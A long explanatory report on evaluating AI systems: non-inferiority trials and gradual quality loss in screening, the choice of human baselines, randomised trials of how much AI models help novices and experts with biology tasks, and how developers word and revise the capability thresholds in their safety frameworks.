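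Radiologists may also lose skill as they use AI. Sánchez describes a study of colonoscopy in which doctors' detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they began using it routinely. That was a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have caused the fall. If radiologists lost skill in the same way, the single reader in MASAI's procedure would be less reliable than the readers in the trial.

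### When a trial can pass a worse process

A new process can pass a non-inferiority trial more easily if the trial is run badly, because mistakes tend to make the two groups more alike. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of participants receive the treatment meant for the other group, the chance of wrongly accepting a worse treatment can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. A trial of AI reviewers would have this problem if people in the human-only group used chatbots.

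Axelsson (2025) explains in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* that the old process must also have good evidence behind it. Lång and colleagues could cite a meta-analysis suggesting that two readers find 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than one reader. A typical grant panel has no comparable evidence that it picks better projects than a cheaper process, so we would learn little from showing that an AI is almost as good as the panel.

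Even well-run trials can let quality decline over several replacements. Suppose each new screening system causes 10% more interval cancers than the last, and each passes a large trial with a 20% margin. The rate would rise from MASAI's 1.76 per 1,000 women to 1.94 after one replacement and 2.58 after four, a total increase of 46%. Larger trials would not prevent this, because each individual loss would still be within the margin.

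Medical researchers call this "biocreep", and it resembles the chains of predicates for medical devices. Biocreep is not inevitable, since some replacements are better than what they replace, and MASAI's results suggest that AI-supported reading may be one of them. But *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, a study of registered and published trials, concluded that the margins researchers choose do not prevent a loss of effect on average.

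One remedy is to measure every replacement against the original standard. *A victim of its own progress* recommends that trials of migraine drugs base their margins partly on the original comparisons with a placebo. In the screening example, no system could exceed 2.11 per 1,000, which is 20% above the original 1.76. The first replacement would pass at 1.94, but the second would fail at 2.13.

An old error rate becomes less useful as patients and equipment change, so researchers may need a new control arm that still uses the original process. This may be difficult in Sweden, where Lund University reports that many regions have already begun to introduce AI-supported screening. The next system there will naturally be compared with radiologists who already use AI.

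### Choosing the people for a human baseline

In many AI evaluations, researchers recruit people to take the same test as the model instead of studying a real workforce. The result depends on who these people are, how long they have, how hard they try and what tools they are allowed to use.

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, recommend testing a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, with the same instructions and tools as the AI. This suits their aim of comparing AI with people in general, but a hospital that wants to replace a radiologist needs a baseline of radiologists.

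Some published "human" scores measure a group's combined answers rather than an individual's accuracy. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) examined SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tests. For six of them, the human score came from the majority vote of five online workers on 100 questions. If each worker is right 80% of the time and they make mistakes independently, the majority is right 94% of the time. A model that scored 90% would beat the typical worker but appear to be below human level. With 100 questions, a score of 90% is also uncertain by about six percentage points either way.

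Online workers may not try very hard. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) recruited 517 people and found that their results often reflected effort rather than ability. The study collected 20 attempts at each problem and used the 80th percentile as the human score. This reduces the influence of people who were not trying, but a model could beat three quarters of the attempts and still score below this human baseline.

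Pay and time also affect the baseline. The 424 participants in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) earned £15 an hour and answered an average of 18 questions in 53 minutes, or about three minutes each. That may fairly test quick online work, but it would underestimate a professional who normally spends an hour on a difficult case. Hourly pay also gives people little reason to take extra care, while a bonus for correct answers might encourage it.

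Evaluations differ most in the tools they let people use. *AwarenessBench* (2026) banned search engines and chatbots, while *AppSci-Bench* (2026) let participants use an AI coding assistant. A ban shows what people can do without such tools, but it may underestimate the performance of an office where everyone already uses AI. The fairest baseline for estimating the marginal risk of replacing staff is usually those staff working at their normal pace with their usual tools.

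The sample must also be large enough to show how much people's performance varies. *AppSci-Bench* had two participants per task, and its AI agent did worse than the better of the two on most tasks. With so few people, one unusually skilled or careless participant can determine whether the agent seems better or worse than a human.

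## How much do AI models add to what people can do with the internet alone?

Uplift trials compare people who have an AI model with similar people who have only the internet. Most trials concern biology, because developers and governments fear that a model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon.

The results depend heavily on the kind of task. Novices do far better with AI on questions they can answer at a computer. But in the largest trial in a real laboratory, which used models from the summer of 2025, AI made no detectable difference to how many novices finished the work. Trained biologists write better protocols with a strong model, but the protocols still contain fatal errors.

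### How an uplift trial works

Researchers randomly assign volunteers to attempt the same task either with the AI model or in a control group without it. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may also be more motivated or skilled than those who don't.

The control group can use search engines, textbooks, videos and scientific papers, because a real attacker could use them too. Researchers have to block AI tools, including the AI summaries that search engines now show above their results.

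Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they give them a harmless task that needs similar skills. Scorers should not know which volunteers had AI, because a scorer who expects AI to help may grade those volunteers more generously. Researchers also pre-register the trial, which means they publish their main measure of success before they start. If they tested twenty measures and AI affected none of them, at least one would still probably look significant by chance.

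Researchers sometimes use the word "uplift" for any improvement from AI and sometimes only for dangerous improvements. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) therefore recommends that they always specify the AI system, the people, the outcome and the comparison.

Early trials tested written plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 RAND study in which 15 teams planned biological attacks, some with a 2023 model and some with only the internet. The study found no significant difference in how viable the plans were. The same year, OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biology experts and 50 students. Experts with the model scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale than experts without it, and students with the model scored 0.25 points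 higher than students without it, but neither difference was significant.

In 2025 Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers, including Anthropic, and listed no such trial for the other six.

### The Active Site trial

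*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory trial run by Active Site, a non-profit research group in Massachusetts. The 153 participants were novices, most of them undergraduates, and each could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. An independent statistician assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the control group. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

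The participants worked with a harmless virus on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of objectives, but no instructions. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks, since failing any one would prevent a person from making a virus.

Two couriers collected the samples under code names and mixed the two groups' samples together before anyone assessed them. After the trial, the researchers lowered the pass mark for one task because the supplies they had provided made the original mark unrealistic. They did not yet know who had used AI, so they could not have picked a new mark to favour either group.

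Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for the separate tasks:

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
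| RNA measurement (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, although the one for cell culture came close. The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% succeeded at cell culture with AI and 63% without, a significant difference. But excluding dropouts can bias a comparison, because the people who stay may differ between the groups.

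Hong and colleagues then combined the tasks in a Bayesian model that accounted for each task's difficulty and each person's skill. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by 1.42. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true figure is between 0.74 and 2.62, and about an 86% probability that AI helped at all. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than a pre-registered result, but several versions of the model gave similar answers.

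Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The steps are closely linked, because someone who completes one is much more likely to reach the next. A result this favourable to AI is therefore more likely to occur by chance than the roughly 1 in 180,000 that would apply if the steps were independent and AI made no difference. They estimate an 81% to 96% probability that AI helped people get further, depending on the task.

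### How many people would settle it

The trial does not show that AI had no effect. If two more people in the AI group had finished the core tasks, that group's success rate would have been higher than the other group's, at 7.8% compared with 6.6%. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

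Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group to succeed. At those rates, a trial with about 75 people in each group would have had a 90% chance of detecting the difference. But the tasks were much harder for novices than pilot tests had suggested. At the control group's actual success rate of 6.6%, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate to roughly 12%.

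The number of people a trial needs depends on the two success rates, p₁ without AI and p₂ with it. For an 80% chance of finding a significant difference with the usual test, it is approximately

*people in each group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²*

| Success without AI | Success with AI | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 80 |
| 6.6% | 13.2% | 320 |
| 6.6% | 9.4% (1.42 times as high) | 1,500 |
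| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |

Active Site would have needed about four times as many participants to detect a doubling of the 6.6% success rate, and about 3,000 people in total to detect an effect as small as its pooled estimate. A trial needs more people when success is rarer, for the same reason that a driverless fleet must cover many miles before its death rate can be estimated reliably.

Researchers can count intermediate steps instead, but they then have to assume that people who get further are more likely to finish. In the cloning task, the AI group was ahead at every step except the last.

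### What forecasters expected

For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before they came out.

| | Core tasks completed, internet only | Core tasks completed, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
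| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were the furthest from both results, but mainly because they overestimated how well novices would do. Their median forecasts imply that AI would raise the success rate by a third, while the superforecasters' imply that AI would double it. A doubling is within the trial's margin of error, so the trial did not prove the superforecasters wrong about the ratio.

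Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Among the 65 forecasters who answered again after seeing the results, the median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Nine raised their estimates, 26 lowered them and 30 left them unchanged.

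The median forecaster expected 7% of the AI group to finish the tasks if someone repeated the trial with newer models in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Forecasters put the risk of an outbreak at 0.7% if a repeat found that 25% finished with AI and 5% without it. They therefore expected a fivefold increase in laboratory success to roughly double the danger, presumably because an attacker has to do much more than complete these tasks.

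### Novices at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect when novices worked only at a computer. They tested 57 people on eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for some of them. Novices with AI did better than novices without it on seven of the eight sets. On one virology test, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without it. Experts without AI scored 22%, with 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

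Zhang and colleagues report that AI made novices 4.16 times as accurate. This figure is an odds ratio, meaning that the odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) were 4.16 times as high with AI as without it. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or about 3.4 times. The two figures are close here because correct answers were rare. If novices had started at 50%, the same odds ratio would have raised their accuracy to 81%, or 1.6 times as high.

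The design was weaker than Active Site's. Forty-seven participants with technical backgrounds each worked either with AI or without it, usually on one task. The other ten alternated between working with AI and without it, in a fixed order. Alternating allows each person to be compared with themselves, but those ten people answered most of the problem sets, so the overall result depends heavily on how well they used AI. Even so, the 95% interval for the odds ratio is 2.63 to 6.87, well above 1.

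The exception was a task in which the researchers gave everyone the scientific paper describing the solution. Novices scored 53% with AI and 58% without it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that AI usually helps partly by finding the right source, and that giving everyone the source removed this advantage.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes a similar effect on written plans. The odds that a non-expert would write a feasible laboratory protocol were 4.7 times as high with AI as with the internet alone (interval 2.8 to 7.9). Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported this as "almost five times more likely", which is correct only if success was rare with the internet alone. The same odds ratio could mean a rise from 5% to 20% or from 50% to 82%. Transformer also reported an internal finding by the institute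 that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they have AI, which counts as uplift only to the extent that similar people fail without it.

Amazon's trial, which Gupta and colleagues ran with the consultancy Nemesys Insights, had less uniform results. People with little relevant training wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. The researchers confirmed a material benefit only for radiological plans. That result calls for some caution, because four separate tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive 19% of the time even if the model had no effect in any area.

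One group in that trial wrote a plan without the model on the first day and improved it with the model on the second. Gupta and colleagues treat the improvement as uplift. But no group revised its plan without the model, so some of the improvement may have come from having a second day to think.

### Why AI helps less in the laboratory

Before the Active Site trial, people had good reason to expect a large effect. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), the leading model scored 43.8% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, while virologists answering questions in their own fields scored 22.1%. The same review concludes that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. The 3.4-fold rise in accuracy that Zhang and colleagues found exceeds the upper end of Active Site's interval for a typical laboratory task, although the two studies had different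 tasks and participants.

At a computer, a novice can submit whatever the model writes, but in a laboratory somebody still has to do the work by hand. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than the novices who used them. On a molecular biology test, for example, the best model scored 49% by itself, while novices with AI scored 25%. The novices' results therefore partly reflect the model's own ability, reduced by people who ignored or misused its advice.

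Novices also struggle to notice when a model is wrong. In Active Site's cloning task, the models often recommended the wrong materials. People with AI requested their first materials sooner than the control group, but they were no more likely to request the right ones. An expert might have spotted these mistakes or asked a better question.

Physical skills are also hard to learn from text. Both of Active Site's groups, including the one with AI, rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. By the eighth week, the people with AI thought it was less helpful than they had in the second week, while the control group had become more convinced that AI would have helped.

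A smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory ran into similar problems. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to complete a three-day task with bacteria, giving five of them OpenAI's o1 model and the other five only the internet. In early tests with a different version of ChatGPT, which could process images and produce speech, the model repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none.

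On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI finished, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in favour of the AI group about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, the paper gives totals of four with AI and three without, but the successes it describes for the group without AI add up to only two. Staff helped participants who got stuck, so the trial does not show how many would have finished on their own.

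Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend choosing a task that almost nobody in the control group can finish, because otherwise AI has little room to improve on the result. But Active Site's experience shows that if almost nobody finishes the task with AI either, the trial needs hundreds of people. A good task is one that few people can do with the internet alone but many could do if the model were as helpful as researchers fear. Nobody knows in advance which tasks those are, so researchers need larger pilot studies.

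### How a trial can understate or overstate uplift

Participants may use the model badly. Active Site gave everyone four hours of training in using AI, yet 40% of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. A determined attacker would have more time and a stronger reason to learn. But people who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture, so practice alone might not have changed the result.

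Refusals can also hide a model's abilities. Anthropic says in the system card it published with Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 that refusals lowered the model's scores in red teaming and uplift trials. It mostly ran those tests on an earlier version without the usual safeguards, though even that version sometimes refused. Testing a model without its usual safeguards measures what it could do for someone who got past them, and overstates what an ordinary user would get. The difference may have been small for the models of 2025, since about 90% of the participants with AI in Zhang and colleagues' study reported no difficulty with the safeguards.

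People in the control group may also secretly use AI. Suppose AI raises success from 10% to 20%. If half of the control group uses it, that group's success rises to 15%, and AI appears to raise success by a third instead of doubling it. In Active Site's exit survey, only four of the 76 people in the control group admitted to using AI, and leaving them out did not change the results. This problem will probably get worse as more websites and programs include AI.

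Other features of a trial can make AI look more useful than it is. Active Site did not let either group email an expert or post questions on a forum. Someone without AI might get much of the same help from people, so the ban probably held back the group without AI more. Participants also know whether they have AI, and those without it may give up sooner.

Some of the trial's simplifications could have led it to overstate or understate how much a model adds. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, and let people do the tasks separately. This probably raised success in both groups, since a real attacker would have to obtain everything and make the parts work together. But a model might also help with planning and purchasing, which the trial could not measure.

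Finally, the models keep changing. Active Site's trial ended in August 2025, and the paper appeared in February 2026. One of the trial's authors writes in a post for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that developers released four new frontier models during the trial. A team of four worked on the trial for more than a year, at a cost of $1.9 million, but companies usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it.

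The author proposes running large trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that companies can run on every model. This would work only if a company can still strengthen its safeguards after release. It would not help with a model whose weights anyone can download, because nobody can recall the copies.

### Trials with experts

Anthropic has run several trials with trained biologists. In the trial for Claude Mythos Preview, people with PhDs but no background in weapons each had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus. Graders checked the protocols for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

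Six people had only the internet, ten had the earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 and twelve had Mythos Preview. Protocols written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, and the best had two. Those written with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. The Mythos Preview protocols were also significantly better than those of the internet-only group. Five protocols that Mythos Preview wrote alone averaged 4.0, so the biologists did not clearly improve on its work.

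A fall from 6.6 failures to 4.3 is an improvement, but every one of these protocols would still have failed. The improvement could matter if an expert could find and repair the remaining errors. Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 failures would be a notable result.

The comparison between models is also uncertain. In an earlier trial, people using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures, fewer than the 6.6 averaged by people using the newer Opus 4.6. Anthropic notes that the conditions differed, because the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three. With only about ten people in each group, chance could also explain much of the difference in failures.

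Later tests measured whether AI can make up for missing expertise. In a test of Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic paired six biologists with people skilled at using AI. The teams worked on a beneficial task, protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the three teams with a general biologist beat all three teams with a specialist. If expertise made no difference, this would happen 20% of the time.

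With Mythos 5.1, two specialist teams scored slightly higher than three generalist teams, but graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart. Together, the two exercises suggest that a strong model removes much of a specialist's advantage in written work. The specialists still noticed some problems that the model had missed.

Graders estimated that the Mythos 5 teams' work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. The teams finished in 16 hours, or about two working days, but no team did the task without AI, so the graders' figure is a guess. In the Mythos 5.1 exercise, seven of the nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model, but nobody tried to do it that way.

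Anthropic's tests of harmful plans had less striking results. Five three-person teams of non-experts used Mythos 5 to plan a biological catastrophe, and every plan had critical gaps. In chemistry, people without relevant expertise did significantly better with Mythos 5 than a control group with only the internet. Biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median uplift score of 2 out of 4, which means it saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists rated it as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it a score of zero.

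Anthropic nevertheless says in *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* that its Claude Fable 5 model could give a malicious actor "significant uplift". It bases this judgement on many tests, but no laboratory trial like Active Site's has confirmed it. MCNAIR's outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination*, encourages the company to run more tests with people and to commission independent assessments of its models.

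### Do experts matter more than novices?

Some biosecurity researchers think that novices' success in trials is the wrong warning sign. Experts know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer, so they may benefit from a model long before a novice does. If developers wait until novices succeed, the danger from experts may already have grown. Past attackers also had training. Scientists with graduate degrees worked on the biological weapons programme of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult, and the FBI concluded that a senior US Army researcher had sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

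The trials give this argument some support. In OpenAI's 2024 study, experts gained more than students, though not significantly. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 was more useful in chemistry to people with more expertise, and that users who knew how to challenge Mythos 5.1 caught more of its errors. But experts have less to gain on tasks they can already do, and some of the experts who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped most where the user knew least.

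The main argument for studying novices is that there are many of them. The added danger from each group is roughly the number of people who would attempt an attack multiplied by the increase in their chance of success. Suppose one person in a million would try, in a country with 250 million adults and 100,000 experts. That means about 250 novices and an average of 0.1 experts would try. If AI raises each novice's chance of success by a thousandth of a percentage point, it adds 0.0025 expected successful attacks, slightly more than the 0.002 it would add by raising each expert's chance by two percentage points.

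With these invented figures, the two groups matter about equally, even though AI helps each expert 2,000 times as much. No feasible trial could detect the novices' gain, because it would need hundreds of thousands of participants even if nobody succeeded without AI. The experts' gain of two percentage points would be easier to detect, but a trial would still need hundreds of experts, and there are few to recruit.

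Experts also differ greatly in skill, which makes small groups hard to compare. One remedy is to have each expert do two similar tasks, one with AI and one without, in random order. The METR post calls for researchers to start piloting expert trials now, and warns that success is harder to define when experts are attempting something new. So far, Anthropic's expert trials have all ended with a written plan, so they do not show how much AI would help an expert carry one out.

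## How much added capability should trigger safeguards?

A trial can show that people do better with a model, but not whether the improvement is dangerous enough to need safeguards. That depends on who might misuse the model, how likely they were to succeed without it and how much harm they could do. Developers mostly rely on capability thresholds, the levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards under their safety frameworks. Few of these thresholds are numerical. Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have strengthened safeguards because they couldn't show that a model was below a threshold.

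### From uplift to risk

The added risk from one group of attackers is roughly

*added harm = number who would try × increase in their chance of success × harm from each success*

Suppose a model makes everyone 1.5 times as likely to succeed in a biological attack. All the figures here are invented and cover one decade.

| | Untrained individuals | Small trained teams |
|---|---|---|
| Number who would try | 200 | 5 |
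| Chance of success without the model | 1 in 100,000 | 2 in 100 |
| Chance of success with the model | 1.5 in 100,000 | 3 in 100 |
| Deaths from each success | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Added expected deaths | 1 | 500 |

Both groups get the same 1.5-fold uplift, but it adds 500 times as many expected deaths through the trained teams. This is mainly because the untrained individuals had almost no chance of success to begin with, so multiplying that chance by 1.5 adds very little.

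A trial could measure only the figure of 1.5, and only on a harmless substitute for the real task. The other inputs are guesses. So few people attempt such attacks that nobody can count them reliably, and a model that makes success look easier may tempt more people to try. No experiment can test an attacker's chance of success without the model. The number of deaths from a successful attack depends on the weapon and on how quickly health authorities respond. If each of these three guesses is probably right to within a factor of ten, and the errors are independent, their product is probably right only to within a factor of about 50, so the estimate of 500 deaths could be as low as 10 or as high as 25,000.

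The calculation can also run backwards, from a tolerable level of harm to a limit on uplift, but the limit would differ for the two groups in the example. Without the model, the untrained group would be expected to cause 2 deaths and the trained teams 1,000. If society would tolerate 100 more expected deaths from each group, the model could make the untrained group up to 51 times as likely to succeed, but the trained teams only 1.1 times as likely.

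Small improvements can also compound. If an attack takes five steps and the model makes each 1.5 times as likely to succeed, the whole attack becomes 7.6 times as likely to succeed. A trial that tested one step would miss most of the effect. Anthropic wrote in its *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* (February 2025) that it was unsure how measured uplift translates into the real world, and that its best estimates came from a probabilistic model.

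Uncertainty about harm can stop a developer from setting a threshold. Anthropic explained in November 2025 that it had no threshold for cyberattacks because it doubted that a single attack would kill thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Its current safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has four thresholds but still none for cyberattacks, whereas OpenAI has had cyber thresholds for years.

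### How developers word their thresholds

In theory, a developer could set a limit on risk itself, such as a maximum number of expected deaths. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) explains that most developers choose capability thresholds because capabilities are easier to measure, though they are a less direct guide to harm. The table gives one threshold for biological or similar weapons from each of six developers. Anthropic's wording is from July 2026 and the rest is from spring 2025.

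| Developer | Who receives help | How much help |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Someone who is not an expert in the subject | "Material uplift" that lets them reliably produce and deploy a weapon |
| Anthropic | People with basic technical backgrounds | The model can "significantly help" them make or obtain a weapon and deploy it |
| Google DeepMind | An attacker with few resources | The model can "significantly assist" with scientific protocols, which substantially increases the attacker's ability to cause mass casualties |
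| Meta | Small groups with low or moderate skill | Enough ability to succeed at complex chemical and biological work |
| Microsoft | Someone with moderate skill, such as a science degree | "Meaningful uplift" in developing and delivering a known weapon |
| OpenAI | Novices with basic relevant training | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat |

Several of these developers also have a higher threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before release for models at the "High" level, and also during development for models at the "Critical" level. In biology, a Critical model could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process without people. Anthropic's higher threshold covers models that could replace one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, so that a well-funded team could develop a new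 weapon with consequences at least as bad as COVID-19's.

Meta's 2025 framework reserved its highest level for a model that would "uniquely enable" one of its attack scenarios. Read literally, this standard is much harder to meet than "significantly help". A model that made an attack ten times as likely would not qualify if the attackers could have carried it out without the model.

None of these thresholds gives a number for the uplift itself. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers must judge for themselves what is "significant", which makes their decisions hard to compare. Two companies could measure the same 1.5-fold uplift and make opposite decisions without either breaking its own rules.

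Other parts of the frameworks include numbers. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its Critical level for AI that speeds up AI research includes producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic would meet a similar threshold if AI research doubled the pace of AI progress or if its models could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost. A company can observe its own research much more easily than it can observe people planning attacks.

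Anthropic clarified in July 2026 that the doubling must be an acceleration compared with past and expected progress, rather than with a world without AI. AI tools that only offset a slowdown with other causes would not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without them.

### Anthropic's numerical limits

Anthropic published numerical limits on uplift in 2025. It wrote in the Claude 3.7 Sonnet system card that a fivefold uplift in a realistic trial would create significant additional risk, while an uplift of 2.8-fold or less would keep risk acceptable. It applied these limits to its trials in which participants wrote plans for acquiring a bioweapon.

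| Model | Average score, internet only | Average score with the model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, outside participants | 24% | 50% | 2.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic staff | 27% | 57% | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25% | 42% | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 25% | 63% | 2.5 |

All four ratios are below the limit of 2.8, but Anthropic judged Opus 4 too close to it to rule out the danger. That was sensible with only eight to ten people in each group. If the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, Opus 4 would have been over the limit with the same plans.

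In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) found no explanation of where the limits came from. They also noticed that five times the control group's score of 25% is 125%, which is impossible unless scores can exceed 100%. The 2.8-fold limit could also be impossible to reach on an easier task. If the control group scored 40%, even perfect plans would give a ratio of only 2.5.

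A ratio of scores also differs from a ratio of chances of success. Every plan in the Opus 4 trial contained a critical failure, so by a strict standard nobody succeeded with or without the model. A rise in the average score from 25% to 63% could come with a large rise in the real chance of success or with no rise.

By November 2025, Anthropic no longer listed the novice trial among its tests. In a new trial with PhD-level experts, it would treat more than a twofold uplift, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of 18, as an important signal. Claude Opus 4.5 produced a 1.97-fold uplift. By the time of the Claude Mythos Preview trial, Anthropic had lowered the critical-failure threshold to 1.8. The average in that trial was 4.3, which would have met the old threshold but was far from the new one.

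Anthropic had warned that it might change the old threshold, which it had called highly conservative. The new threshold may well be better, but a threshold does little to constrain a company that can move it as its models get close.

Anthropic now describes such limits as a "useful reference point". Its chief executive and another senior officer make the final decision after considering all the evidence. Under its 2026 policy, a developer should make a "strong argument" that its safeguards are adequate, and Anthropic says it can't yet specify which tests will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. This approach lets the company set aside an arbitrary number when better evidence contradicts it, but makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether two models were held to the same standard.

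### From proving danger to failing to rule it out

Anthropic uses some tests to show that a model has reached a dangerous level and others to show that it has not. On one set of virology tasks, for example, a score above 80% indicated danger and a score below 50% ruled it out. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.7%, so the result was inconclusive.

A safety framework needs a rule for inconclusive tests. Such a test leads to no safeguards if the framework requires proof of danger, but it makes safeguards necessary if the developer has to rule danger out. In Active Site's laboratory trial, for example, the 95% interval for the effect of AI on a typical task ran from 0.74 to 2.62 times the chance of success without AI, so the trial did not prove that AI helped. It would narrowly rule out an uplift above Anthropic's old limit of 2.8, but not one above 2.

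Developers could once rule out danger with quick tests, because models answered biology questions worse than experts did. That changed in early 2025, when OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to the METR post by an Active Site trial author. A high score doesn't prove that a model can help someone in a laboratory, but developers can no longer use low scores to rule that out.

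Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with its stronger set of protections, called AI Safety Level 3. These included filters that monitor questions and answers for help with weapons, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the company had not determined that the model needed these protections, but wanted to refine them before they became necessary. Anthropic said it might remove them if Opus 4 proved to be below the threshold for requiring them.

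The evidence of danger was limited. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reported that a 2024 laboratory pilot with eight people had found no uplift. Ho and Berg thought existing tests did not provide strong evidence that models could help amateurs make bioweapons, but they considered the precaution largely justified because the tests could not rule this out either. By September 2026, Anthropic had concluded that its newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1, did pass this threshold.

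Anthropic has not always responded in the same way when it could not rule out a danger. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored slightly too high on tests for Anthropic to rule out, from its score alone, that it could do the job of a junior AI researcher. The company then relied partly on a survey of 18 employees, none of whom thought the model could fully replace a junior researcher. This was reasonable because the tests covered only short tasks, but the employees were judging their own company's product.

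Anthropic seems to rely on its best judgement for the higher threshold on new biological and chemical weapons. In June 2026 it decided that Claude Mythos 5 was below this threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 in September, again with some uncertainty. MCNAIR points out in its outside assessment that the tests behind the September decision may have involved fewer than ten experts. Relying on best judgement is a weaker standard than the one Anthropic applied to Opus 4, because a developer can believe that a model is probably below a threshold without being able to rule out that it is above it.

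### OpenAI's finding about Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had rated its earlier models no higher than High. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says a model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

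Neither description mentions what attackers could do without the model. OpenAI therefore didn't need a control group, and it reached its conclusion after a few days of tests and expert assessments. A threshold based on how much a model helps novices takes much longer to check, because testers have to recruit novices.

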